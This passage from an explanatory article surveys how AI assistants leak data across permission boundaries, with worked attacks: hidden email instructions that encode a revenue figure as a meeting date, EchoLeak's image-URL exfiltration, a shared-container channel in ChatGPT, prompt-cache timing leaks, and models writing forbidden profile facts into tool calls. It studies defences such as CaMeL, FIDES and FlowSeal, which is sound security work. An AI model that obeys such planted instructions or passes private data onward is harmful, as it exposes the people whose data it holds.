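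The reports also don't establish how common the problem is. TechRadar's *Microsoft Copilot has access to three million sensitive data records per organization* (2025) cites a finding by the security company Concentric AI that Copilot accessed almost three million confidential records per organisation in the first half of 2025. But Copilot also accesses confidential records when a payroll manager asks it about payroll, and the figure does not show how many records reached someone who should not have had them. Concentric AI also sells protection for such data.

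Wrong labels can undo more elaborate defences too. *Protection Is Not One Event* reports that some remained vulnerable when 5% to 10% of documents had randomly corrupted labels, which for Dana would be 50 to 100 files. Guessing permissions from the wording of a question can't replace accurate lists. In another study the survey covers, a confidentiality filter missed about a quarter of what it should have caught when users left out the project's name.

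Companies can also mark files as sensitive and set a policy that stops Copilot from processing them. This helps when access lists are too broad, but only if the software applies the policy correctly. ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails* describes a fault, first noticed in January 2026, that let Copilot process emails it should have skipped. Microsoft said that nobody gained access to anything they were not already authorised to see. That may not have reassured companies that relied on sensitivity labels because they did not trust their access lists.

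### Copies that outlast the original

Permission lists that are correct in the document store can also be wrong in the assistant's copy of it. In *ConfusedPilot*, RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues (2024) deleted documents from SharePoint and then repeatedly asked Copilot the same question. Copilot kept using a deleted document for about 164 seconds. When they deleted only the relevant text from a document, Copilot kept using that text for about 183 seconds.

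The cause was the ordinary index that Copilot searched. Microsoft's software updated it at intervals, because checking every document again for each question would have been slow. RoyChowdhury and colleagues point out that this could expose a file shared by mistake. If Dana shares a confidential file and withdraws it a minute later, before anyone opens it, she would normally consider it safe. But the software may have copied the file into the index in that minute, and Copilot could then reveal its contents to someone who asks. Their timings are for deleted text, however, so they don't show how long Copilot continued to apply a withdrawn permission.

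Three minutes is a short time, and Copilot has changed since 2024, but the design itself causes such delays. In its 2026 documentation for Azure AI Search, Microsoft still warns of a lag before the service recognises a change in permissions. The index can also hold only a limited number of permissions for each file, 32 for one type of storage and 1,000 for SharePoint, and Microsoft warns that the service might not enforce any beyond the limit. The later filter can avoid the lag if it checks the current list in the document store just before the software passes a result to the model. A permission that Dana withdrew a minute ago then no longer counts, which is a good reason to use both filters despite the extra work.

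Training makes longer-lasting copies. itelio's *(Updated) Microsoft 365 Copilot*, which reproduces a Microsoft notice, says that Copilot Tuning stores copies of the selected SharePoint files while the tuned agent is active, and possibly for up to two years. In its answers to customers' questions, Microsoft recommends treating each tuned model itself as a copy of its training data, and says that changing or deleting the originals does not change the model. If Dana takes Eli off the list for one of the training documents, the rule from Bhatt and colleagues would bar him from the whole model, but an administrator may have to remove him by hand. If someone whose data was used in training makes a valid legal request to delete it, the company has to retrain the model.

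## Outsiders who never log in: instructions hidden in messages and documents

Most of these checks begin with a login, which the software uses to determine whose permissions to apply. Fay can reach Dana's assistant without logging in, because it reads the emails she sends to Dana. Someone who edits a shared file or publishes a web page can reach it the same way. Anyone who can write to Dana can therefore try to instruct a program that has her permissions.

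*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a smart home where guests may leave messages for the owner but may not open the front door. A guest leaves a message telling the assistant to open the door. When the owner asks the assistant to read out recent messages, the assistant, which can work the lock, has both the owner's request and the guest's instruction in its context. Ji and colleagues combined a request and an instruction of this kind, gave them to a system trained to resist such attacks, and report that the attack was still highly feasible.

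### A revenue figure disguised as a date

In an example from Bhatt and colleagues, stolen information is disguised as a meeting date. Suppose Fay is the attacker and Dana the victim. Fay sends a friendly email asking Dana to suggest a day for a meeting. Hidden text in the email, perhaps white letters on a white background, tells the assistant to look up a project's revenue in millions and propose that day of the month. Dana asks for a draft reply. The assistant searches her mailbox, using both her request and Fay's email to decide what is relevant, and finds that the revenue was $7 million. It drafts a reply suggesting 7 May. Dana approves it, and Fay learns the revenue from the date.

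Dana could reread that draft and find nothing wrong with it. The assistant opened a revenue report to arrange a meeting, which is suspicious, but the draft doesn't show this. If her software listed the documents the assistant opened for each draft, she might notice, provided she read the list.

An output filter has the same difficulty. It can look for "$7 million", but it can't block every date, because Dana needs to arrange meetings. Filters also generally don't know what each recipient may read. Checking the incoming email is no more reliable. Fay's request is wrong because it comes from Fay, and Bhatt and colleagues point out that Dana's manager might properly ask for the same revenue figure.

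A single date can't convey much information. The day of the month has 31 possible values, and adding one of sixteen half-hour slots in the working day gives 496 combinations. But if Fay reschedules once, the two replies together have 496², or 246,016, possible combinations, which is enough to convey any salary below €100,000 to the exact euro.

The same thing can happen in a document that several people edit. Fay hides her instruction in the text. When Dana asks the assistant to improve a paragraph, the assistant's rewrite includes information that Fay isn't allowed to see, and Fay reads it there.

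This example explains how the attack works but doesn't measure how often it succeeds. It also shows that checking the requester's permissions is not always enough. When Quarkslab hid instructions in a web page, its repaired tool refused to fetch the record because the logged-in patient had no right to it. Here Dana is logged in, and she is allowed to read the revenue report. The cause is still the one Hardy described, because Fay gets a program to use rights she doesn't have. But to stop her, the software has to check the permissions of the person who will receive the reply.

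### EchoLeak

In 2025 Aim Labs discovered that an outsider could extract data from Microsoft 365 Copilot by sending an email to an employee of the victim company. The attacker had no account at the company and could not ask Copilot anything directly. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack from Aim Labs' findings.

Copilot would later retrieve that email while answering one of the employee's questions. Instructions in the email led it to put sensitive details from its context into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's software then automatically tried to load the image, which sent the details to the attacker's server. Security researchers call this a zero-click attack because the employee didn't have to click a link, though the employee did have to use Copilot.

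Microsoft had several defences in place. A classifier looked for injected instructions, but the attackers' email read like an ordinary request to a human colleague. A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but it missed one way of writing them. The software loaded images only from approved domains, but one of these belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch content from other addresses on request. Even without a language model, that service fits Hardy's description of a confused deputy fairly well.

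Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025, Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and both made it public in June. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) gives its severity score as 9.3 out of 10 and reports no evidence that anyone had used it maliciously.

Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of someone using prompt injection to steal data from a production system. That seems overstated, since no real theft is known. Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", had been collecting similar flaws for two years. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists examples from ChatGPT, Google Bard, Slack and many other products, starting in April 2023. Willison adds that vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route through which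 the data left.

Blocking the route works well when the route is an image that nobody needs, but it doesn't stop the coded date, which leaves in a reply that Dana wants to send.

EchoLeak also shows a practical problem with participant-aware access control. The employee seemed to be the only person who would read Copilot's answer and was allowed to see every document it drew on, so a check on the known readers would have passed. The rule protects data only if the check covers every place the output will go. Reddy and Gujral recommend keeping outside email apart from internal documents in the model's context. Microsoft's patches reportedly added options to exclude such email in some situations, but excluding it makes Copilot less useful when the answer is in a customer's message.

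### Three capabilities, and a limit of two

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a quick test for designs that are vulnerable to this kind of theft. An assistant fails the test if it has access to private data, exposure to text that an attacker could have written, and a way to send information out. An attacker can then trick it into finding private data and sending it away. The last condition is easy to meet by accident, since loading an image or offering a link can send information out. A mailbox meets the first two conditions, because it contains private messages and anyone can send mail to it.

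A shared assistant meets the conditions even more easily. If Eli can message Dana's assistant, his messages are text that an attacker could have written, and the assistant's replies carry information out to him. The assistant meets the remaining condition if it can access even one file that Eli isn't allowed to read.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the test into a limit. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of three properties: it processes untrustworthy input, it can reach private data or sensitive systems, and it can change things or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should not act on its own and needs, at a minimum, human approval or another reliable check. The third property is broader than Willison's third condition, so the rule also covers damage such as a deleted file.

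Meta applies the rule to an assistant that manages email, and its three options work out differently when Dana has to answer Fay:

| Property removed | Meta's email assistant | Dana's reply to Fay |
|---|---|---|
| A: untrustworthy input | Reads mail only from trusted senders | Impossible, because Fay's email is the one to answer |
| B: private data | Has no access to sensitive data | Uses only the 30 documents Fay may open |
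| C: external communication | Writes only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft | Dana checks the draft, and 7 May still goes out |

Meta warns that people sometimes confirm requests without checking them, but Dana can read her draft carefully and still reveal the revenue. Restricting the assistant to trusted recipients doesn't help either if Dana's clients are on the list. The remaining option is to remove private data, which here amounts to participant-aware access control.

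### How often hidden instructions still work

An owner might hope to keep all three capabilities by relying on the model to ignore hidden instructions. Models have become much better at this. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's report that GPT-5.6 Sol had six times fewer prompt-injection failures than a production model from four months earlier. Shim, Karim and colleagues consider the progress great enough to leave such attacks out of their own study.

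The attack success rate depends heavily on the system around the model. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark in which several agents divide up a job, and tests five models from different companies on it. Without a special defence, 12.9% of the attacks succeeded.

Willison is deeply suspicious of products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, because in web security that is a failing grade. An attacker can keep trying. OpenAI's tests put GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate against hidden instructions at 3.77%. If each of twenty emails from Fay had that chance of success, independently of the others, the probability that at least one worked would be

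1 − 0.9623²⁰ ≈ 0.54

Real attempts are not independent, since a model that resists one wording may resist the next for the same reason, and a clever attacker learns from failures. But Fay can send twenty emails with very little effort or expense.

### Planning before reading

Software can also prevent Fay's text from determining what the assistant does, however the model interprets it. Willison proposed one way to do this in 2023, using two models. A privileged model sees Dana's request and can use tools, but never sees Fay's email, which goes to a quarantined model that has no tools. If Dana asks for a summary, the quarantined model writes it and the privileged model has it displayed without reading it.

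Researchers at Google DeepMind found a flaw in this design and published an improved version, CaMeL, in 2025. Willison (2025) explains both in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. Suppose Fay requested a document at her last meeting with Dana, and Dana asks the assistant to send it. The meeting notes contain the document's title and Fay's address. The privileged model plans to open the notes, extract the title and address, fetch the document and send it. The quarantined model extracts the title and address. Anyone who can write in the notes can add an instruction that makes the quarantined model return a different address. The assistant then follows its plan exactly and sends the document to that address.

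In CaMeL, the privileged model writes its plan as a short program, and an interpreter made of ordinary code runs it. The interpreter tags every value. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes these tags as recording where the value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against the owner's policies. The planted address came from the meeting notes, so under a policy that allows documents to go only to known addresses, the interpreter would block the email or ask Dana about it.

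The plan and the policies protect against different things. A fixed plan stops an attacker from adding an action, but the attacker may still influence the values the plan uses. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* with agents that click through web pages. The agents' plans included a step for closing cookie notices. An attacker who drew a fake notice inside an advertisement could get an agent to click on it and land on a malicious site without departing from its plan. The researchers doubt that policies could easily prevent this, because a click at some point on a screen has no fixed meaning for a policy to check.

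The separation can also break down when agents pass work to one another. Peters-Gill and colleagues gave each of three agents its own copy of CaMeL. One read a database of job applicants, another coordinated the work, and a third sent messages. When they planted an instruction in the database, the first two agents correctly treated it as untrusted data. But the coordinator included the resulting summary in its request to the third agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed the applicants' details to an outside address. In the benchmark, giving every agent its own CaMeL cut successful attacks from 12.9% to 0.2%, and a version that sent instructions and data between agents separately cut them to zero.

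### Labels that follow the data

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, developed a related system at Microsoft called FIDES, which relies more openly on labels. Every piece of data has a list of people who may read it and a mark that says whether it is trusted. A combination of two pieces carries the restrictions of both, and it is untrusted if either piece was. FIDES can then enforce two rules:

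- A tool call that has real consequences may go ahead only if it came from trusted information.
- A message may go out only if everyone who receives it may read all the data behind it.

To stop a single email from making all the assistant's later decisions untrusted, FIDES stores such text in a variable and gives the planning model only the variable's name. The model can order a tool to send the contents to Dana's manager without reading them. If it needs to know something about the contents, it can put a question to a separate model that has no tools, and limit the answer to a fixed form such as yes or no. There is no room for an instruction in a yes or a no, so an owner may decide to let the assistant act on it. (Enough of those answers would still reveal a salary, as Eli's seventeen questions showed.)

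Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, travel and messaging tasks with planted attacks. FIDES stopped every attack when it had suitable policies, but some attacks succeeded when it had none, even though the variables were still in place. Ji and colleagues also report that no attack succeeded against their defence, which labels each agent, tool and database and blocks forbidden paths between them.

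Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) say in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that systems with this protection, such as CaMeL and FIDES, complete up to 30% fewer AgentDojo tasks because the rules also block harmless actions. They think the comparison is unfair because the unprotected agents in such tests act as though a person had approved everything, whereas real products often stop and ask before taking consequential actions. A system with labels has to ask only when the labels don't settle whether an action is safe.

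Their improved planner is given the rules in advance and tries to avoid breaking them, which cut the number of approvals by a factor of up to 1.9 compared with FIDES. If an email contains ten jobs for the assistant, the planner can also ask Dana to confirm once that she trusts the email, instead of asking her to approve ten separate actions.

### Would CaMeL stop 7 May?

Bhatt and colleagues argue that the coded date also defeats CaMeL. They say the attack still works when the plan is fixed, and that an attacker can get around CaMeL's policies by hiding the information in a code.

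They are right that Fay can't add a step to a fixed plan. But a sensible plan for drafting a reply to her would be to read her email, work out what background the reply needs, search for it and write the draft. She doesn't need to add a search, because the plan already includes one, and her email affects what the model searches for.

The argument about codes is much weaker. CaMeL tags information by where it came from, regardless of how the reply expresses it. The quarantined model read the revenue report to write the draft, so the draft inherits the report's restrictions whether it contains "$7 million" or "7 May". Under an example policy from Peters-Gill and colleagues, one of whom also worked on CaMeL, the assistant may not email anything derived from private data to a person who may not read that data. Fay may not read the revenue report, so the interpreter would block the email. *The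 LLMbda Calculus* (2026) supports this reasoning by proving that, in a small programming language with similar labels, changes to untrusted data cannot affect any value labelled as trusted, however indirect the route. The same logic should hold for secret data and public values.

So CaMeL can stop the date example only if the owner has set that policy. The experiments by Peters-Gill and colleagues and by Foerster and colleagues used no policies on data, so their results are good evidence about hijacked plans but can't be used to judge how CaMeL handles coded dates.

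The software also has to recognise that the draft is going to Fay. In the version where Dana approves the reply, the assistant only shows text to Dana, who is allowed to read all the data behind it. If she then pastes the text into her mail program, the assistant never makes a tool call that a policy could check. FIDES, as Costa and colleagues describe it, normally treats answers to the user as harmless. To catch the date, the system would have to count Fay as a reader of the draft as soon as Dana asks for a reply to her.

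Owners may also prefer a looser policy. Kolluri and colleagues allow a message if every recipient may read the data or if the decision to send it came from a trusted source. Costa and colleagues explain that when the user's own request leads to a disclosure, the user presumably intended it. That is reasonable when Dana asks the assistant to tell Fay the delivery date in a contract that Fay may not open. But Dana also asked for the reply that contained 7 May. In both cases she requested an email to Fay, and the assistant wrote it using a document that Fay may not open, so a rule based only on labels has to allow both or block both.

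If the system blocks both and asks Dana what to do, it can tell her that the draft draws on the revenue report, which Fay isn't allowed to read. That is far more useful than asking whether the draft looks all right, but Dana may stop reading such warnings after she has seen dozens of them. Willison quotes CaMeL's developers as saying that prompt injection is not fully solved, partly because people must write and maintain the policies and may tire of approving exceptions.

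Information can escape without appearing in any labelled value. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of a program that fetches a web page as many times as a secret number specifies. Each request is harmless, but anyone who can see the page's access log can count them. The paper suggests capping such loops or combining the requests into one. FIDES doesn't cover such leaks because Costa and colleagues judged that preventing them would rule out too many ordinary tool calls. But Fay would find them hard to exploit in CaMeL because her email can't add a loop to the plan.

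### A model as the last check

Asking Dana about every doubtful message would be tiresome, so some designers give the decision to another model. FlowSeal, which Shim and colleagues presented in September 2026, combines labels with such a model. Ordinary code tracks which sensitive records the assistant has read and intercepts everything the assistant tries to write or share. If the recipient is neither approved nor banned, a separate model compares the outgoing text with the protected records and returns "safe" or "blocked".

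Shim and colleagues tested it against people who wanted private information and asked for it in roundabout ways. One attack invited the assistant to fill in its section of a shared page. Another asked it to clean up a list of true and false facts about someone, so that the entries it left in place revealed which were true. The last made the request in one channel and had the assistant write the answer in another. They compared FlowSeal with an assistant whose instructions set out a strict procedure for obtaining consent:

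| Attack | Private items leaked with written instructions | With FlowSeal |
|---|---|---|
| Shared page | 52.2% | 0.5% |
| List to clean up | 75.6% | 2.3% |
| Two channels | 43.8% | 2.2% |

FlowSeal completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 44.7% for the strict instructions. The best of the other defences completed 75.9% but leaked far more. In a small trial with real Gmail and Notion accounts, the clean-up attack's leak rate was zero with FlowSeal and 34.7% with another defence that used a model to judge privacy.

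FlowSeal did much worse when sharing was the right thing to do. In tests where the person concerned would consent if asked, it shared only 32.7% of the information it should have, compared with 61.0% to 85.6% for the other defences. Shim and colleagues attribute this to the assistant asking for consent less often.

The low leak rates also depend heavily on the checking model. When Shim and colleagues replaced it with a rule that let everything through to unknown recipients, leaks in the shared-page attack rose to 24.9%. With a rule that blocked everything, leaks stayed at 1.3%, but the assistant completed none of the harmless tasks. Their proof of confidentiality therefore does not cover mistakes by the checker.

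That exception could let the coded date through. The checker receives only the protected records and the outgoing text, so that an attacker's messages can't influence it. It would receive a report listing revenue of $7 million and a friendly reply suggesting 7 May, but not the email in which Fay explained the code.

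## Leaks that remain when each user's permissions are checked

The coded date needed an attacker who had planned ahead, but private data can also leak without one, even if the software checks every reader's permissions correctly. Checking who may read a fact does not control where the assistant sends it next, or what someone can work out by combining it with other facts. Data may also leak between people who share an assistant's memory, or between strangers who share the computers it runs on.

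### Allowed to read, but not to pass on

Suppose Dana asks her assistant to prepare an offer for a client, using a tool that sends the details to an outside marketing service. The assistant may read the client's profile and may use the tool, so both permission checks pass. Neither check covers which facts from the profile the assistant puts in the request. It could include the client's income, which may be in the profile for a loan application and should not go to a marketing company.

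Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Claws in Plain Sight*, tested this with invented profiles of a person's age, gender, income bracket and occupation. They asked models to write a tool call for a neutral product offer, which was not supposed to contain any of these facts. In most sessions the prompt also contained a memo, of the kind an attacker could plant in a document, with a request for the facts as part of a compliance review. Five models each ran once under every combination of six levels of pressure and four versions of the privacy rule, for a total of 120 sessions.

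| Privacy rule in the prompt | Sessions with a protected fact in the tool call |
|---|---|
| None | 20 of 30 |
| Share as little as possible | 18 of 30 |
| Do not send these four facts | 14 of 30 |
| Do not send them, whatever a memo says | 8 of 30 |

When a model leaked anything, it usually leaked most of the profile, an average of 3.25 of the four facts. Leak rates ranged from 20.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 75.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Under the strictest rule, two DeepSeek models leaked nothing, while Sonnet 4.6 leaked in four of its six sessions.

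Those samples are too small to rank the models. Haiku's low rate is also doubtful because the researchers could extract a tool call from only 14 of its 24 replies, and the rate counts the other ten as sessions without a leak. Among the 14 usable replies, the rate would be 36% (five leaks). The software captured every call locally and sent nothing, so the study shows that models write forbidden requests, but not that any data reached a company.

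A user might not notice such a leak, since many applications show the assistant's reply but not the tool call behind it. The two DeepSeek models leaked in 26 sessions, and none of the replies in those sessions contained the wording that Dong and colleagues used to detect a model making an exception to the rule.

A website can get a similar result with an ordinary form. Cheong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GapLeak*, studied agents that fill in web forms, for example to return a purchase. The user supplies the item, the date and the reason, but the form also asks for something else, which a person might leave blank. The agents tended to search the user's account or files for the answer, and they sometimes also filled the form's optional fields with other private records they had read during the search. Across three agent programs and six models, unauthorised disclosure averaged about 37%.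 Some of the disclosed information was about third parties, such as a job applicant's references.

Cheong and colleagues conclude that least privilege is not enough, but in their tests the software let the agent open sources it was supposed to avoid. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle concerns the rights a program holds, so an access-control engineer could reply that nobody had applied it. Applying it would be awkward, because an agent that returns a purchase has to log in to the shop, and that login also gives it access to the whole order history. When the agents were told to follow least privilege, they completed only 30% of their tasks and still disclosed something in 77% of those.

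Both teams would instead check the finished request before it is sent. In *GapLeak*, a check that removed unauthorised content from each field just before submission eliminated over 96% of the disclosures without reducing the number of tasks completed. Dong and colleagues built a monitor that checks each value in a tool call against its source, purpose, destination and field. In a small trial on saved sessions, it blocked all 21 forbidden calls and let through all three permitted ones. It recognises only exact values and listed conversions, such as from an income to a price tier, so it would miss a paraphrase.

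Participant-aware access control would also stop the leak by keeping the whole profile out of the context, but then the assistant couldn't write an offer that needed any fact from it.

This route is much older than language models, since any program that sends customer records to an outside company can send too much. But a memo in a document can influence which fields a model sends, which isn't true of an ordinary program.

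### The total with and without Priya

Users can also work out a forbidden fact from permitted ones. Eli isn't allowed to see what Priya earns, but he helps with budgets, so he can open two reports on her department. One gives the total yearly pay of all eight people as €512,000. The other, written to plan for Priya's leave, gives the total for the other seven as €428,000. Eli can subtract to find that Priya earns €84,000 a year.

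€512,000 − €428,000 = €84,000

Every check passes because Eli is on the list for both reports. Researchers were already studying this in the 1970s as the inference problem in statistical databases, such as a census, which answer questions about groups while keeping each person's record secret.

The database could refuse to give any total that covers fewer than, say, five people, but both of Eli's totals would pass. It could also refuse a question about a group nearly the same as an earlier one, but Eli can get around this with three groups. Suppose twelve people work in Priya's office, five of them in design and six in sales, and Priya is the only one in neither team. The office costs €744,000, design €310,000 and sales €350,000.

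€744,000 − €310,000 − €350,000 = €84,000

A stricter database records the answers it has given each person and refuses any query whose answer, combined with those, would reveal a salary. Two colleagues can defeat this by each asking for one total and sharing the answers.

Another defence adds a random error to every total. If the typical error is €10,000, the department's total is still accurate to about 2%. But the errors in two totals combine, so Eli's subtraction has a typical error of

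√(10,000² + 10,000²) ≈ €14,000

He learns only roughly what Priya earns. The database must not add a new random error each time he repeats a question, or he could ask a hundred times and take the average.

These defences suit a database that calculates its answers from individual records. Dana's assistant finds totals already written in reports, so the exact figures are in the text and the software can't determine which people they cover. Dana could remove Eli's access to one of the reports, but only if she notices that the two together reveal a salary.

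A model probably makes this kind of inference easier. Without an assistant, Eli would have to know that both reports exist and think of subtracting one from the other. If he asks an assistant what Priya earns, it could find both reports and do the subtraction for him, even if it searches only the documents he may open. He could have done this himself, so the assistant gives him no new rights. But in practice, Priya's salary stayed private because hardly anyone would have gone to the trouble of working it out.

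There is little direct evidence for this, because the closest experiments measured something slightly different. In the negotiation tests by Huang and colleagues, a model worked out private facts from conversations, which shows that models can make such inferences. *GateMem* (2026), a benchmark for assistants whose memory serves many people, found that GPT-4o-mini's failures in medical scenarios often came from indirect requests, including attempts to infer a protected fact, rather than from blunt ones. But the protected facts were in the assistant's memory, so the model leaked them rather than deducing them from permitted information.

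Dong and colleagues tested whether a model would reveal a forbidden fact indirectly, through another choice it made. They set a person's income to $75,000, $175,000 or $275,000, told two DeepSeek models not to use it, and checked whether the product tier in the tool call changed. The tier was "standard" in all 60 calls. When the instructions allowed income to determine the tier, the models used it correctly in all 30 calls. These results are reassuring, but they cover only one field and two models.

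The subtraction does not require a language model. If assistants do make it common, it will still be an old failure, though one that now takes much less effort to cause.

### Notes that one assistant keeps for several people

*Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, says that current systems with several agents either let every agent read all of the shared memory, which leaks private information, or give each agent its own store, which prevents the agents from learning from one another.

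In the simplest leak, a search of shared memory returns another user's notes. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes experiments with invented users in which any one of three measures blocked the leak: separate stores, a filter by owner, or an ownership check after the search. *AIM* (2026) builds the ownership rule into the search index, so a search by anyone but the owner cannot return a note marked private. It follows a 2025 design called Collaborative Memory, which has private and shared stores and a map of which users and agents may work together. These are all permission checks, like the audience labels that Liu puts on each note, and they work for the same reasons.

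Systems that check permissions can also have ordinary bugs. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of the live version of MemClaw, a memory service from Caura.ai, where Margalit works. A program could fetch another agent's note by its ID, because the service identified the caller but then checked only that the caller and the note belonged to the same customer. The paper calls this a classic confused deputy, and the company fixed it during the study. The bug resembles the fault in Quarkslab's medical assistant, which fetched any history by its patient number.

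The problem is harder when a model decides which notes to share. *PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) presents 265 workplace scenarios, such as assigning tasks or discharging a patient, in which nobody attacks the system. It labels each fact with the people who may know it. In one design, every user had an agent that saw only that user's data and could message the others.

With GPT-5.6-Sol and no lasting memory, 14.9% to 28.0% of the facts that a user should not have seen reached that user's agent, depending on how strongly the prompt stressed privacy. When Gupta and colleagues gave each agent a private memory and access to a shared one, the figure rose to between 35.6% and 50.0%. The share of needed facts that the agents gathered also rose, by 14 to 25 percentage points, so an owner would have good reason to switch the memory on.

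To get these rates, Gupta and colleagues ran each scenario three times and counted a fact as exposed if it escaped in any run. Every agent could read the shared memory, so a private fact counted as exposed as soon as an agent saved it there, even if nobody retrieved it. Each agent also had a private store for such facts, but the model often failed to use it, so the shared memory's lack of access rules, which an access-control engineer would blame, was not the only cause of the leaks.

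*GateMem* gave the model access rules, told it who was asking, and left it to apply the rules. Its 91 long scenarios are set in hospitals, offices, schools and homes. With the full history in its context, GPT-5.4 broke the rules in 10.4% of the medical tests and 33.9% of the office tests. These rates include cases where it should have refused or left something out and did not, even if no secret appeared. With a search that also took the requester and the rules into account, the office rate fell to 19.9%. The medical rate stayed about the same, at 10.9%, but the share of proper medical requests answered correctly fell from 91.4% to 37.1%.

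Rules for memory can't depend only on the type of information. *Who Remembers What?* (2026) bases its privacy labels on individuals' survey answers because people differ in what they want to keep private.

An assistant can also misuse a note that everyone is allowed to read. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hospital assistant that several people use to find out how many patients there were last year. By default, it counts the calendar year. One user tells it that "last year" means the past twelve months, and it saves that definition. When someone else asks the same question, the assistant applies the saved definition without saying so and gives the wrong number.

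Yang, Li and colleagues found that, with GPT-4o, notes of this kind changed 57% to 71% of later answers, depending on the dataset. They deliberately paired each note with related questions that the assistant otherwise answered correctly, so the rate in a real office would probably be much lower. They also tried rewriting each exchange before the assistant saved it, to remove anything that applied to only one person. This cut the rate from 57% to 6% in a simulated Slack workspace, but only from 71% to 33% for one of the patient databases, where memories included program code that could still carry the old convention.

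Strictly speaking, this is contamination rather than disclosure, because the second user gets a wrong answer and no secret, but the two can overlap. In *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026), agents sometimes applied another user's preferences, such as one for business-class flights, even though the prompt labelled whose they were and described them as weak hints. If Dana's assistant books business class for Eli because Dana prefers it, he may well guess how Dana travels. Patlan and colleagues, whose work Yang, Li and colleagues build on, showed in 2025 that an attacker can also plant such notes.

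Fetching another person's private note is an old failure, and filtering notes by owner prevents it. Misapplying a note that everyone may read is closer to something new. Ordinary software saves a preference as a setting under one account and applies it only there, while an assistant saves free text and a model later determines what it applies to. A person who works for several clients can make the same mistake, but an access list can't prevent it because everyone is allowed to read the note.

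### Separate accounts on the same machines

Giving each person a separate assistant and memory doesn't help if the underlying system connects them. Check Point Research, part of a security company, found such a connection in ChatGPT and published its report on 8 September 2026, according to OffSeq's *The Shared Clipboard Inside the Sandbox* (2026).

ChatGPT runs code in containers, isolated environments that cannot contact other accounts' containers. However, TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* explains that all the containers could reach one internal service that supplied software packages. A container could attach text to a package there, and any other account's container could read that text.

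An attacker could leave instructions in that text, then give the victim a prompt or a shared conversation that told ChatGPT to look there. While answering the victim's question as usual, ChatGPT would carry out the instructions and leave the results in the same place for the attacker to collect. In Check Point's demonstration, ChatGPT retrieved emails from the victim's connected Gmail account. OpenAI confirmed that it had shut down the internal service. eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session* reports that the channel was already closed when Check Point completed its report.

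Checking permissions at Gmail would not have stopped this attack, because the request came from the victim's own session and the victim is allowed to read those emails. The attack combined an old fault with a newer one. The old fault was the common package service, which acted as a hidden channel between supposedly isolated programs, a problem security researchers have studied since the 1970s. The newer fault was indirect prompt injection, because the model obeyed text it found in that channel. OpenAI could remove the old fault completely by closing that service.

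Shared caches are a less obvious way for information to pass between users. AI companies store the calculations for the beginning of a prompt and reuse them when another prompt begins with the same text, so the reply starts sooner. If Fay's requests use the same cache as Dana's, Fay can guess how one of Dana's prompts begins, send that text, and time how long the reply takes to start. A quick start suggests that somebody recently sent a prompt with that beginning.

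Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 providers in September and October 2024. They detected caching at eight. At seven of those, including OpenAI, all customers shared the cache for at least one model. At least five providers made changes after the researchers warned them. Gu and colleagues compare the leak to Meltdown and Spectre, which used similar timing differences in computer processors, so this kind of leak also predates language models.

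An attacker who knows how a prompt begins can use yes-or-no answers to guesses to recover the words that follow, one at a time. Suppose each of the next eight words is one of four possibilities. Testing each word separately takes at most 8 × 4, or 32, guesses, while guessing all eight at once could take 4⁸, or 65,536.

In *KeyPooling*, Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026) carried out this attack on one commercial service and recovered all eight words of a text they had planted. The bill for each request showed how much of the request came from the cache, so they didn't need to time anything. They needed many extra requests because each guess also enters the cache and can make a wrong word look right later.

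The service was a relay, a company that forwards many customers' requests to AI providers. A relay identifies each customer at login but often sends everyone's requests through a single account. The provider keeps its own customers apart but treats all the relay's customers as one customer. Dana's assistant had the same fault when it identified Eli as the person asking but searched the document store as Dana.

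Sun and colleagues tested five programs used to run relays. By default, none assigned each customer a separate provider account, and when two customers shared an account, all five programs let one customer detect the other's prompts. On OpenRouter, a large relay, they found the leak for 12 of 28 popular models. The tests were inconclusive for 11 models, negative for one, and not run for the other four.

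The attacker must reproduce the start of a prompt exactly before the cache discards it, and learns only that some customer sent it. Coding assistants make the start easier to reproduce, because many begin every prompt with the same long public instructions. Private text in ordinary language would be much harder to recover than words chosen from a list of four.

A provider can stop the leak by giving each user a separate cache, but *CachePrune* (2026) points out that this loses much of the saving in time and memory. *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (2024) suggests reusing text only in blocks of several tokens, so an attacker has to guess a whole block at once. If each token has four possibilities, guessing four tokens as a block would take up to 256 attempts, compared with 16 when guessing them one at a time. Sun and colleagues don't count such obstacles as security controls, because they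 slow the attack but don't separate customers. They would share the cache only for the public instructions at the start of a prompt and separate everything after that by customer. In their model, this raised costs by 1.7% to 2.5%.

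## What real incidents turned on

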